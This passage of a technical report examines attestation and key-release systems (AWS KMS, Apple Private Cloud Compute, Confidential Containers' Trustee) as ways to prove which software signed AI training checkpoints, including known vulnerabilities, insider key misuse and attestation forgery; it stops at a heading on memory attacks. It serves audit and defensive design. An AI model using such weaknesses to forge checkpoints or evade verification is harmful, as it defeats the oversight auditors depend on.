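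To prevent that, the policy can forbid everyone from replacing it. AWS normally blocks a policy that would lock out the person submitting it, so the owner has to bypass that check deliberately. If the policy also requires PCR0, the company can't keep using the same key after updating the enclave's software. This might be bearable for a training run of a few months, although the company would have to plan for a serious bug halfway through.

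Forbidding policy changes may not be enough, because AWS also allows access through grants, which are permissions separate from the key policy. To convince an auditor, a company would also have to block new grants and show that no old ones remain.

AWS Support can also restore access to a key that nobody can manage. Trail of Bits doubts that Support checks whether an enclave depends on the key, and concludes that full end-to-end trust is therefore hard to achieve. *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation* (Wittig, 2024) warns that an account administrator could abuse the recovery process, and recommends organization-wide limits on who can change the account's contact details. These limits help a company control its own staff, but are less useful to an auditor because the company under audit sets them.

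A checkpoint auditor needs to know the policy's whole history, from the creation of the signing key until the deletion of the KMS key that protects it, because a copy from the day of signing doesn't rule out an earlier leak or a later forgery. Confidential Containers has an open-source key broker that does a similar job to KMS, and at least lets someone other than the cloud provider run the broker that releases the keys.

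Trail of Bits suggests public monitoring that would alert users when a key policy changes, including when AWS Support changes it, though monitoring could not prevent such a change. Trail of Bits knows of no public, append-only log of KMS key policies.

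## Apple Private Cloud Compute: node keys and the public software log

Apple Private Cloud Compute (PCC) has a public, append-only log that records software releases but not key policies. The releases run on PCC's servers, which Apple calls nodes. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks that a node is running a logged release, then encrypts the request so that only nodes that pass this check can read it.

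PCC processes requests from Apple's AI features, called Apple Intelligence, when a request needs a larger model than the device can run. Apple announced the service in June 2024 and released it that October, according to Mortensen's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2025). Mortensen's company, Confident Security, offers a similar service to customers outside Apple.

### Why the user's device does the checking

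With end-to-end encryption, as in iMessage, a company's servers pass on data they can't read. A large AI model needs the request in readable form, so some server has to decrypt it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the risks this creates in an ordinary cloud service. The operator may promise not to log requests, but outsiders can't tell whether a new version of the software logs them. A load balancer, which distributes work among servers, may record thousands of requests while engineers trace a fault. Administrators can usually log in to the servers during an outage, so attackers have a reason to steal their passwords.

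Apple set five requirements for PCC:

| Requirement | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | A node uses the data only to answer the request, then deletes it |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, and load balancers never hold the decryption keys |
| No privileged runtime access | Nodes have no remote login or debugging tools, even for emergencies |
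| Non-targetability | An attacker can't steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised node |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the nodes run it |

A request contains the prompt, the choice of model and some settings. It reaches a node in four steps:

1. The device asks a load balancer for nodes and receives a small set that are likely to be free.
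2. The device checks each node's certificate and attestation evidence, and compares the node's measurements with the log.
3. The device encrypts the request with a payload key, then wraps that key to the public keys of the nodes that passed.
4. One of those nodes unwraps the payload key, processes the request and returns the answer.

This resembles the envelope encryption in AWS KMS, but here the user's device is the relying party. If someone in the data center installs a server with altered software, devices won't wrap a payload key for it, and it will receive only ciphertext.

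Apple also writes the program that makes these checks, a background process called `privatecloudcomputed`. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, its source code is public in the Thimble project. Apple could still ship an update that skipped the checks, but the update would be on customers' devices, where researchers could find it, whereas a change to an ordinary cloud server leaves nothing for outsiders to examine. PCC therefore protects users quite well against intruders and rogue data-center staff, but its protection against Apple itself depends more on the risk that Apple would be caught.

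### From the factory to a certificate

Apple gives each node a certificate before putting it into service so that devices can tell a real node from an imitation. The certificate covers keys derived from a secret unique to the node's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on Apple's chips that protects keys. The AI model runs outside the Secure Enclave, which is therefore different from an SGX or Nitro enclave despite the similar name.

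The checks begin at the factory, where Apple lists the node's components and takes high-resolution images of them. Workers then seal the server and activate a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams examine it again and compare records from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process.

Apple describes the last stage in a 2026 audit report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young. Apple's certificate authority for nodes is offline and signs certificates only in a formal ceremony that requires members of three separate Apple teams. One ceremony may cover thousands of nodes, so Apple has automated most of the steps with a toolkit. The participants first confirm that their toolkit version is approved. Each node must then pass five checks to get a certificate. The toolkit also obtains the node's measurements and compares them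 with the approved values in the transparency log.

An auditor can have the toolkit repeat one check on one node and show the full responses, or can redo the check by hand. Other controls confirm that the signing hardware has issued no certificates outside a ceremony, because one extra certificate could make a fake node look genuine to every device.

A checkpoint auditor could use a process like this. Unlike an RA-TLS certificate, which could come from any genuine Intel processor, a PCC certificate shows that Apple inspected and accepted the machine. If a company also deposited a dated record of each ceremony with an outsider, the auditor would know that the node's identity key existed by that date. A thief who extracted a different chip's key years later couldn't add it to the old record.

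This still requires trust in Apple, which makes the chips, runs the certificate authority and operates the nodes. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Mortensen, who calls the identities from provisioning DCIKs, gives hypothetical examples of failures. If Apple generated the keys badly, or put the same private key in every node, the evidence would be worthless, however good the software was. As with AWS, this evidence would be weak in an audit of the company that signs it.

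### Keeping other code off the node

PCC closes the gap that SEV-SNP leaves for code loaded after launch. Secure Boot starts only software that Apple has signed. After that, a node can run only programs in its trust cache, a list that Apple signs and approves for that particular node. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the node is running. The node also blocks programs from generating new machine code in memory. Apple can therefore say that the attestation covers all the code on the node. The model's files have the same kind of integrity protection.

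Before handling user data, the node enters Restricted Execution Mode, in which only processes with a specific policy can run. This blocks administrative and debugging commands. The node has no general-purpose log and sends out only metrics and log entries whose format Apple has defined and reviewed in advance. The data volume gets new random encryption keys at every restart, so data written before a restart is unreadable afterwards.

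The restrictions on code would suit a training system, since an auditor could assume that the program listed at startup was still the only one running weeks later. But training has to save checkpoints that survive a restart, which the storage rule doesn't allow, so the approved software would need a deliberate way to export them.

A node's behavior can change even if its code doesn't. Apple's Security Guide for PCC has a chapter on settings that operators can change while a node runs and on files that the node receives from the cloud. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded the Guide's expanded table of contents on July 7, 2026. In training, a setting can determine which data the model learns from, which is another reason to attest a hash of the configuration, as Nitro allows.

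### The attestation bundle and the request key

Apple calls a node's attestation evidence an attestation bundle. Its published CloudAttestation code builds the bundle on the node and validates it for the device. To apply Apple's rule, the device needs the node's public key and software measurements, and a reason to believe that both belong to the same certified node.

The software measurements have to match a log entry exactly, but Apple approves software separately for each node, with a signed startup ticket in the Image4 format. According to the contents list that ConductAtlas recorded, one of the Guide's appendices explains how to convert such a ticket into a standard form that represents the release. The conversion presumably drops whatever is specific to one node, so that thousands of nodes can match a single entry.

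Apple says the Secure Enclave guarantees that nobody can copy or extract the private keys that decrypt requests. A key bound through report data instead depends on an ordinary program to keep its private half secret. With Apple's design, the checker has to trust the Secure Enclave and its firmware, but a bug in the much larger AI software shouldn't expose the key. Apple publishes the Secure Enclave's firmware unencrypted so that researchers can examine it.

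Checkpoint signing could benefit a great deal from the same separation. An intruder who took over the training software might get the security processor to sign false checkpoints, but could not take the key and keep signing after losing access. An auditor would still need reliable dates for the signatures to know which checkpoints were signed while the intruder had access.

Mortensen warns against overstating the link between the key and the software. The link is meant to let only the accepted environment decrypt the request, but the device doesn't keep checking the software while the node works. It relies on Secure Boot and the trust cache to keep the result of its earlier check valid.

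### Requests that use several nodes

PCC can split a request among several nodes, and newer features make this more common. The Guide's contents list describes a "PCC Agent" that runs on proxy nodes and calls tools on other nodes. A node validates the other nodes' attestations on behalf of the user's device, which doesn't check every node itself. The Guide calls this transitive trust.

This is sound if the first node's software is correct and not malicious, since the device has already checked which software that node runs. A serious bug in that software may make the node's checks on the others worthless.

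In a large training run, a signing node could likewise check the evidence from several hundred worker machines and then sign one statement about the whole group, so that the auditor had a single signature to start from. The signing node should also save that evidence, so that an auditor who later learned of a flaw in the node's checks could repeat them with corrected software.

### Hiding whose request it is

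Apple assumes that a capable attacker with physical access might compromise a few nodes despite the inspections. It therefore tries to make those nodes useless for spying on a particular person, an approach it calls target diffusion.

A relay run by another company, which Mortensen identifies as Cloudflare, forwards each request so that PCC doesn't receive the device's internet address. The device shows that it may use the service by presenting a single-use credential based on blind signatures, which let the issuer sign a credential without being able to recognize it later. The load balancer receives no information that identifies the user, so it can't send that person's requests to a chosen node. The device encrypts each request for only a few nodes, so one compromised node can read only a small share of the traffic. Apple designed the choice of nodes so that outsiders can check it statistically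 for bias.

A checkpoint signer can't get this kind of protection from being one of many, because an attacker who wants to forge a company's checkpoints knows which key to attack and needs to succeed only once.

### How the log proves its contents

If Apple published its approved releases as an ordinary list, devices would have to trust it not to change the list later or send different lists to different people. A transparency log makes such changes detectable. Apple compares its log to the one that protects iMessage users' keys. The IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025) describes a transparency log as a verifiable data structure in which users look up values by label and version. Mortensen describes the PCC log as a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one is left.

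Suppose that a log contains four releases, R₁ to R₄. The operator first hashes each release's entry:

h₁ = H(R₁), h₂ = H(R₂), h₃ = H(R₃), h₄ = H(R₄)

The operator then combines the hashes:

a = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

b = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root₄ = H(a ‖ b)

The operator signs the root, which is a fingerprint of the entire log. Real logs also mark single entries and combined pairs differently so that nobody can present one as the other.

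**Inclusion.** To confirm that R₃ is in the log, a device gets h₄ and a from the operator. It computes h₃ from the release that the node reports running, then b from h₃ and h₄, and finally the root from a and b. If the result equals the signed root, R₃ is in the log. The device doesn't need R₁, R₂ or R₄. Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of releases it can cover, so a log of about a thousand entries needs ten hashes per proof, and one of a million needs twenty.

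**Consistency.** Apple later adds R₅ and R₆. The new values are

c = H(h₅ ‖ h₆)

root₆ = H(root₄ ‖ c)

Someone who saved root₄ needs only c to check that the new log still contains the old one. They compute H(root₄ ‖ c) and compare it with the new signed root. If the operator had replaced R₂, then h₂, a and the combined hash of the first four entries would all be different. To hide this, the operator would need a false c that still produced the new root when hashed with the saved root₄, and nobody can find one if the hash function is sound.

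These proofs don't stop an operator from maintaining two logs, each consistent with its own past, and showing one to researchers and the other to a victim. To detect this, people have to compare the roots they have received. Apple forbids such conflicting views in its rules for web certificate logs, which browsers and devices use to detect fraudulent certificates. In PCC, Apple runs the log, approves the software and makes the devices, so the comparison is most useful when someone outside Apple makes it. Anyone can use Apple's research tools to verify that the log is consistent, but they see only the log that Apple shows them.

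An inclusion proof is a small file that can still be checked after the node is gone, so an auditor could archive it with a checkpoint. With a dated root, it would show that the signing software was public by that date, but not when the node's key existed. Someone who later stole a node's identity key could therefore still forge a bundle that named an old logged release. Adding a hash of the signing key, or of each checkpoint, to a log would prevent this.

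### What a log entry guarantees

Suppose an insider or a government wants Apple to run a version of PCC that saves people's requests. If Apple leaves the version out of the log, devices won't encrypt requests for nodes that run it. If Apple logs it, the entry is public and Apple can't remove it without detection. So Apple can't secretly run such a version for ordinary users unless it also changes their devices or shows them a false log.

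The measurements in the log entry don't show what the software does, so Apple also promises to publish the software image within 90 days of logging it, or once relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. A harmful release could in principle process requests for up to three months before outsiders could examine it. Devices enforce the requirement that a release be in the log, but someone has to check that Apple publishes the image on time.

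Mortensen's sample code accepts a program only if the log lists it and a reviewer has approved it. Apple's rule doesn't require the review, which is understandable, because a phone that waited for outside reviews couldn't use the service on the day of an urgent security update. A checkpoint auditor can wait for the review.

Apple publishes complete binaries, but source code for only some security-critical parts, under a limited license. Reviewers must therefore analyze much of the system as machine code, which is slow. For old evidence, though, binaries are easier to check, because an auditor can hash the saved image directly instead of rebuilding it with a compiler from years ago. Ideally the archive would contain both the source and the binaries, along with the build process that turns one into the other.

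An append-only log also keeps releases with known bugs. A device that accepted anything in the log might accept an old, vulnerable version, so something other than the log has to exclude it. Apple could do this by refusing to approve the old release for any node, since Secure Boot requires that approval. An auditor looking back has a different problem, because a release that was reasonable to trust in 2026 may turn out to have been faulty.

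### Outside researchers and a flaw from 2026

Apple provides a Virtual Research Environment, which runs the node software in a virtual machine on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. The environment includes a virtual Secure Enclave. Researchers can list the releases in the log, download their binaries, start a node, send requests to a demonstration model, and modify the software to study it. Apple gave selected researchers and outside auditors early access before opening the environment to everyone.

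Apple also pays for reports of flaws, up to these amounts when the program began:

| Flaw | Maximum award |
|---|---|
| Remote attack that runs any code with any permissions | $1,000,000 |
| Remote attack that reveals request data outside the protected system | $250,000 |
| Access to such data from a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
| Running unattested code from a privileged position on the network | $100,000 |
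| Accidental disclosure through a deployment or configuration error | $50,000 |

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a flaw that earned $150,000. Drinor, a researcher who works with the security firm, used the research environment to find it in `darwin-init`, the first ordinary program to run when a node starts, which downloads and installs the rest of the software. The program didn't properly check file names inside some archives, so an attacker could write files where they didn't belong, with full system privileges. Drinor used this to redirect a node's telemetry, including data about its AI processing, to an outside server. One function that should have validated the configuration was empty in Apple's published source code.

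The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), gives Apple's milder description, that an attacker in a privileged network position might be able to leak sensitive information. Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3. The award equals the maximum for revealing user data from such a position, so Apple evidently took the finding seriously.

The faulty program was part of the genuine software, so its measurements matched the expected values and comparing them couldn't reveal the bug. Publishing the software did help, because an outsider could find the flaw without access to Apple's data centers. The record also gives the exact release that fixed it. If nodes had signed checkpoints, an auditor with the saved evidence could pick out the ones signed by nodes running earlier releases and examine them again.

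### Two audits of node provisioning

Researchers can test the software on a Mac, but they can't visit the factory or watch a certificate ceremony. Apple commissioned outside audits of this part of the system, which produced SOC 3 reports, short public reports in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. Ernst & Young's *SOC 3* (2025) covers July 31, 2024 to July 31, 2025, and the second report covers May 1, 2025 to April 30, 2026. Together they cover 21 months without a gap.

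In the report of June 25, 2026, Ernst & Young concluded that Apple's controls were effective throughout the period and gave reasonable assurance of security, processing integrity and confidentiality. The auditors looked at the provisioning system, which includes the hardware chain of custody, the tests that a node contains genuine Apple chips, and the issuing of certificates. Cryptography can't prove to a user's device that these steps were done correctly.

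Ernst & Young's examination also excluded users' devices, and the firm gave no opinion on Apple's overall cybersecurity program or on the performance and integrity of its AI services. Some nodes are in buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC. The auditors did not test those companies' physical security, but Apple reviews separate audit reports on the companies each year.

The report is public, but Ernst & Young wrote it for Apple, members of Apple's security research program and business customers, and tells other readers that they may not rely on it. A regulator who wanted to rely on a similar audit of checkpoint keys would probably need to be named as an intended user from the start. An audit during the training run would also be much more valuable than one commissioned later, because an auditor can't observe a key ceremony after it has happened.

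### Google's servers since June 2026

On June 8, 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported. Apple had built its newest models with technology from Google's Gemini models, and the most demanding tasks now run on NVIDIA GPUs, while Apple's own nodes continue to operate. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* calls this the service's first use of third-party data centers. Apple already rented space from companies such as Equinix, but for its own servers, whereas Google supplies and runs the new ones.

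The new nodes combine Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs, and Titan, a Google security chip that checks the machine's startup. They have no Apple Secure Enclave. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) say in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built an open-source version of the host software, which runs underneath the virtual machines. Confidential computing normally treats the host as hostile and leaves it out of the attestation evidence. Apple includes it in the software that researchers can inspect, partly because a hostile host might learn secrets through side channels even when it can't read memory directly.

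Three of Apple's additions would also help with checkpoints:

- **A hardware ledger.** Apple keeps a verifiable, append-only record of all the Google hardware in PCC. If a training company kept such a record, an auditor could reject evidence from any machine outside it, including a processor that an attacker had bought and broken into.
- **Two roots of trust.** For components that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation depends on at least two independent vendors. An attacker who extracted one vendor's attestation key, as researchers have done through physical attacks, could not forge the evidence alone.
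- **A separate home for keys.** The attested keys are in their own confidential virtual machine, which receives no outside input directly. The large and complicated AI software runs elsewhere. A checkpoint signer could follow the same layout.

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) concludes that compromising a single vendor isn't enough to break the chain of evidence. Apple's own promise covers only components that could leak data. Google also both makes the Titan chip and operates the servers. If Titan is one of the two roots for a component, only the other root protects users from Google itself.

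Apple said in June that the Google nodes would gain the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview. It planned to publish all the nodes' software, give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode, and update the Security Guide later in the year. The second audit period had ended in April, so neither SOC 3 report covers these nodes.

Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if a government demanded data from Google under an obligation that Apple didn't share. As long as the protections hold, Google could hand over only encrypted requests. The harder case is an order to help defeat the protections, for example by giving investigators physical access to the machines. The hardware ledger and the second root of trust would make that more difficult, but Apple can't control Google's building the way it controls its own.

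## Confidential Containers: the key broker

AWS runs the service that releases keys to its enclaves, and Apple writes the software that checks its own nodes. Confidential Containers is an open-source project with a similar set of services, called Trustee, that anyone can run. The owner of a secret can keep it on their own machine and send it to a TEE in someone else's data center only after checking the TEE's attestation evidence. But letting anyone run Trustee is a problem for checkpoint signing, because the operator can change its rules or copy the secrets it holds.

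### Services inside and outside the TEE

A container packages a program with everything it needs to run. Companies often use Kubernetes to start and manage containers in groups called pods. Pods on the same machine normally share one operating-system kernel. Confidential Containers uses another open-source project, Kata Containers, to give each pod its own small virtual machine, which runs in a TEE such as AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX.

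Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* describes five components:

| Component | Location | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Key Broker Service | Trustee | Receives requests and releases or refuses secrets |
| Attestation Service | Trustee | Verifies evidence |
| Reference Value Provider Service | Trustee | Stores the expected measurements |
| Attestation Agent | Inside the TEE | Collects evidence from the hardware |
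| Confidential Data Hub | Inside the TEE | Fetches secrets for the program |

The Attestation Service is the verifier, and the key broker is the relying party. NVIDIA's *Attestation* notes that Trustee can run on a computer without confidential-computing hardware or a GPU. The project recommends running it in a trusted environment, which could be a local server, a third party's machine or another TEE.

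### From request to secret

The guest (the pod's virtual machine) and the broker follow a protocol that Ding Ma, James Hunt, Jia Zhang and others developed. *KBS Attestation Protocol* specifies four messages, after which the guest can ask for secrets:

1. **Request.** The guest sends its protocol version and its type of TEE, such as `snp` or `tdx`.
2. **Challenge.** The broker returns a nonce and a session identifier, which the guest attaches to its later messages as a web cookie.
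3. **Attestation.** The guest generates a temporary key pair and obtains hardware evidence that covers the nonce and the public key. It sends the evidence, the nonce and the public key, which the protocol calls `tee-pubkey`.
4. **Response.** The broker passes the evidence to the Attestation Service. If the evidence is valid, the broker returns an attestation token, a signed file that contains the results and can also contain `tee-pubkey`.

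The guest then requests a secret by a three-part path, such as `run7/key/signing`. If the broker's policy allows it, the broker encrypts the secret with a new symmetric key, encrypts that key to `tee-pubkey`, and sends both. The guest can request more secrets with the same cookie or token. Its temporary key stays valid until the next challenge.

This exchange resembles the one between a Nitro enclave and AWS KMS. In both, the attestation-bound key is used only to receive secrets, so a program needs a different key to sign checkpoints.

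Encrypting the secret to `tee-pubkey` protects it from anyone who intercepts the traffic but doesn't authenticate the sender, since anyone can encrypt to a public key. The protocol relies on HTTPS to authenticate the broker but doesn't specify how the guest learns the broker's public key. The setup examples in Confidential Containers' documentation use plain HTTP. With this setup, the machine's operator could pose as the broker and give the guest a signing key the operator knows. KMS users face the same danger. The remedy, which is similar to the one for KMS, is to use HTTPS and include the broker's certificate in the guest's attested configuration.

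### One hash for the nonce and the key

The guest puts the nonce and `tee-pubkey` in a JSON object called the runtime data. JSON allows the same data in a different order or with different spacing, which would change its hash. To avoid this, according to Confidential Containers' *Key Broker Service (KBS)*, the Attestation Service sorts the entries at every level by name and writes them as a compact string before hashing them:

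r = SHA-384(sorted, compact form of {nonce, tee-pubkey})

SHA-384 is the default hash function. The Attestation Service compares r with the report data that the hardware signed.

If r covered only the key, someone who had obtained an old temporary private key, perhaps through a bug since fixed, could replay the matching evidence and receive new secrets. If r covered only the nonce, the machine's operator could let a genuine guest answer the challenge, substitute the operator's own public key in transit, and receive secrets encrypted to that key. Separate evidence for the nonce and the key wouldn't help either, because an attacker could combine new evidence for the nonce with old evidence for the key.

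The Attestation Service copies structured runtime data into the token, so an archived token may already contain the nonce an auditor needs to repeat this check.

### Which container is running

The launch measurement doesn't normally identify the container. Confidential Containers' *Features* explains that guests with different container images can have the same measurements by design, because each guest downloads its container after the guest starts. The owner can also let the program inside the guest request evidence with any report data. The documentation warns that this makes "evidence factory" attacks possible, in which another customer's container produces evidence interchangeable with the owner's.

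A checkpoint auditor who compared only the launch measurement would have the same problem, because the evidence could come from either the training program or a ten-line script that signs whatever it receives.

Init-data, a configuration file that the host gives the guest at startup, can close this gap. On SEV-SNP and TDX, the hardware evidence has a separate field for the file's hash. The guest checks the file against that hash and won't start the pod if it doesn't match. On machines with a virtual Trusted Platform Module, the Attestation Agent records the hash in register 8 after launch.

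Init-data can include the broker's address and certificate, and an agent policy that limits what the host can ask the guest to do. The policy can restrict the guest to a container image with a particular hash and refuse commands from outside. An auditor with the saved file can therefore trace the evidence to one container. The auditor needs to read the policy carefully, because a guest with a permissive policy would still produce valid evidence. Some examples in the documentation permit every request, including requests to run commands in the guest and to replace the policy.

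kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), from a cloud provider that tested the system with IBM Research, describes an administrator who tries to spy on a pod. The agent policy blocks the administrator's commands. The administrator then edits the init-data to allow them, but this changes the attested hash, and Trustee withholds the secrets. The second defense works only if one of Trustee's policies checks that hash.

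### Two policies

Trustee has separate policies for judging the evidence and for releasing secrets. Administrators write both in Rego, a language for access rules.

The attestation policy compares the evidence with the reference values. It gives each device a status of "affirming", "warning", "contraindicated" or "none". It can also rate eight aspects of the guest, such as its hardware, configuration and executables. For example, a rating of 2 for executables means the guest loaded only approved programs while booting. This policy depends mainly on how guests boot, so most users can keep the default and supply their own reference values.

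The resource policy decides whether to release a particular secret, based on its path and the attestation token. Suppose a company has two secrets for a training run:

| Secret | Conditions for release |
|---|---|
| `run7/login/packages`, a password for the company's package server | The CPU's status is "affirming" |
| `run7/key/signing`, the key that signs checkpoints | The CPU's status is "affirming", the executables rating is 2, and the init-data specifies the approved container |

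A guest with the right kernel but the wrong container would get the password but not the signing key. A guest with a modified kernel would get neither, because its measurements wouldn't match the reference values.

The default resource policy is much weaker. It refuses only the fake evidence that developers use for testing, and releases any secret to any guest whose evidence comes from a real TEE, whatever software that guest runs. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* describes a commercial version of Trustee with a "Permissive" profile for testing, which allows all requests, and a "Restricted" profile for production. An auditor would need to see a company's actual policies, because they can tell little about which programs can get its keys from the fact that it uses Trustee.

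### Sealed secrets

Kubernetes can give programs passwords and keys itself, but that would expose these secrets to the administrators the TEE is supposed to exclude. With a sealed secret, Kubernetes handles only a reference or an encrypted value, and the Confidential Data Hub turns it into the real secret inside the TEE. The program then reads the secret from a file or an environment variable, as usual.

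There are two types of secret. A vault secret contains the path of a secret in the key broker. An envelope secret contains the secret itself, encrypted, and a key management service decrypts it, so the decryption key can stay inside that service. The project supports two such services, Alibaba Cloud's and eHSM.

Tekton (2025), an open-source system for building software, used sealed secrets to protect a key that signs build records. A checkpoint signer could get its key the same way. However, Confidential Containers' example of a sealed secret has placeholder text instead of a signature. If the guest doesn't check a real signature, an operator might be able to change the reference to point to another secret, much as the parent of a Nitro enclave can swap wrapped keys.

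### Evidence from GPUs

A confidential pod that runs an AI model needs evidence from its GPU as well as its CPU. The guest collects the GPU's evidence first and includes a hash of it in the CPU's report data. The CPU's signature therefore covers the GPU evidence, so the operator can't remove or replace it on the way to Trustee. The broker separates the CPU and GPU evidence, and the Attestation Service gives each device its own result. But the CPU doesn't inspect the GPU, so the relying party depends on the measured guest software to collect evidence from the GPU that the program will use.

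NVIDIA's *Early Access* guide adds that the Attestation Agent switches the GPU to its ready state as part of this process.

According to a review build of NVIDIA's *Attestation*, Trustee by default sends GPU evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service for evaluation. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* describes the same combination for checking GPU hardware and firmware. A company that runs its own Trustee therefore still depends on an online service. This requires little extra trust, since the company already relies on NVIDIA's hardware, but an auditor may not be able to repeat the query years later. The archive should include the service's response, as with Intel's discontinued service.

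A guest with many GPUs can produce a token too large for a web request's headers. NVIDIA's solution is to turn off `verbose_token`, which presumably removes details an auditor would want. The company running the guest could save the full evidence separately.

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists the hardware in its first production release, from May 2026, including H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 GPUs. Pods can use several GPUs on some of these platforms, but every GPU on the server must be in confidential mode. NVIDIA describes this release as a system for inference, which means running a finished model.

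### Passing on the token or the evidence

A guest can prove its state to another organization in two ways, which Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee* calls the passport and background-check models. In the passport model, the guest gets a token from a verifier and shows it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the guest gives its raw evidence to the relying party, which sends it to a verifier. Trustee supports both. For the passport model, one organization runs a broker that issues tokens, and another runs a second broker that accepts them and releases secrets.

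| | Token | Raw evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient checks | The verifier's signature and results | The hardware's signature, the measurements and the report data |
| Whom the recipient trusts | The hardware makers and the organization that ran the verifier | The hardware makers and a verifier of the recipient's choice |
| Lifetime | Five minutes by default | No fixed limit, but certificates may expire |
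| Date | Time of issue, under the verifier's signature | None from SEV-SNP or TDX |

The recipient of a token has to trust the verifier's software, policies, reference values and signing key. The five-minute limit restricts how long someone can use a token to get secrets. An auditor can still check an expired token's signature and treat the token as a record of what the verifier found at the time.

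The signed date is useful for checkpoints because a token from an outside organization's verifier can show that a public key existed on a certain day, as the verification reports from Intel's old service did. The runtime data would need to contain the checkpoint-signing key, because `tee-pubkey` is only temporary. The Attestation Service can run without the key broker and accepts other runtime data, so an auditor could use it to issue such tokens during training.

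The default settings don't suit a long-lived record. If the operator hasn't configured a signing key for tokens, the Attestation Service creates a new RSA key pair. Red Hat's sample log shows this, with no certificate for the key. Each token includes its public key, so the signature can still be verified later, but an outsider can't tell whose key it was, and anyone could make a similar token on a laptop. The verifier therefore needs a permanent key with a certificate, and its operator must guard that key because a thief could use it to backdate tokens.

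The auditor also needs to know which software and rules produced the result. An older sample token in Confidential Containers' documentation includes a hash of the attestation policy, which an auditor could compare with a saved copy. Identifying the software takes more care because, according to NVIDIA, the installation file for Trustee v0.21.0 downloads the newest images available rather than the ones for that version. NVIDIA provides exact hashes to use instead.

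Keeping both the token and the evidence would be best, because the token provides a date and the evidence lets an auditor redo the check if the verifier turns out to have been faulty or dishonest.

### Who controls the broker

The key broker can read its secrets in plaintext and by default stores them as files on disk. It can use a hardware security module instead, but according to Confidential Containers, it is still designed to read the secrets out as plaintext. An administrator of the broker might therefore be able to copy a signing key without changing any policy.

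The administrator can also make the broker release the key to other software. In Red Hat's version, an administrator can edit the resource policy, the CPU and GPU attestation policies, and the reference values with one command each. If the administrator of a training company's broker approves a second program for an hour, that program receives the same private key as the approved signer. As with a KMS key policy, an auditor can't detect this from the approved signer's evidence.

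The owner of the secret could run the broker. In NVIDIA's *Conclusion* to its reference architecture, the company that provides an AI model controls the keys that decrypt it, which protects the model from the operator of the servers. This works because the company wants to keep those keys from unapproved software. With checkpoint signatures, the AI company would own the signing key but might want to sign a false checkpoint. An auditor could run the broker instead, but then the auditor could forge signatures, as could anyone who broke into the auditor's systems.

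The broker can also run in a TEE and be attested itself. kvant runs Trustee in IBM's Secure Execution, a TEE on LinuxONE mainframes, and says even the operator can't access its contents. kvant calls the resulting chain of trust close to unbreakable, but it is a vendor describing its own product. In March 2026, the Confidential Containers project was still developing official support for running Trustee inside its own pods.

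Somebody still has to verify the broker's evidence without relying on that same broker, and an auditor could do this directly with separate software. Administrative access is harder to deal with, because Trustee accepts new policies from anyone who holds the administrator's private key, and a TEE doesn't prevent the legitimate holder from using that key. kvant's example is about an administrator of the cluster that runs the pods and doesn't cover who can change Trustee's policies. An auditor would need the broker's attested configuration to include the policies and block later changes, and would also need to know how the signing key got into the broker.

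For checkpoints, it is probably better for the guest to generate the signing key itself and use Trustee only to verify the evidence for it. A restart would then require a new key and new evidence, but the broker's administrator would have no copy of the key to misuse.

### Advisories in 2025 and 2026

For a time, any client could also replace Trustee's attestation policy without the administrator's key. OSV's *CVE-2025-61779* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that the service for setting the policy didn't check whether the sender was an administrator. An attacker could have loosened the rules so that a modified guest received an "affirming" status, along with any secrets that depended on it. Version 0.15.0 fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 8.7 out of 10.

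Because of this flaw, a token from an earlier version may also record the result of a policy that an attacker had replaced. An auditor with the raw evidence could check it again under the correct policy, but this wouldn't show whether the broker had also released the signing key to another guest. The vulnerability listing *confidential-containers* includes an earlier flaw, CVE-2024-51997, from November 2024, which let someone alter a token without Trustee detecting it.

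An April 2026 flaw in Kata Containers let an untrusted host write files into the guest, which the TEE and the agent policy are supposed to prevent. NIST's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026) covers Kata versions from 3.4.0 until the fix in 3.29.0, and Confidential Containers from 0.9.0 until 0.20.0. NVIDIA's May release uses the corrected version of Kata.

A host that exploited this flaw after startup might have changed a signing program or its input, and the raw evidence would still pass verification, even under a sound policy. As with the 2026 flaw in Apple's nodes, an auditor could use saved evidence to identify the affected checkpoints, provided the archive records which guest image each measurement belongs to.

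## Hardware attacks that forge attestation evidence

Someone who steals a platform's attestation key can sign evidence for any measurement and any public key, so one theft endangers every relying party that accepts that type of processor. Sardar treats BadRAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, all described below, as practical examples of the diversion attacks that begin with a stolen key.

Researchers have forged attestation evidence on Intel and AMD servers in two ways. Some extracted a key, which an attacker can use years later without the machine. Others tampered with a running platform to make it produce a false report, which requires a vulnerable machine for each forgery.

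### Attacks on server memory

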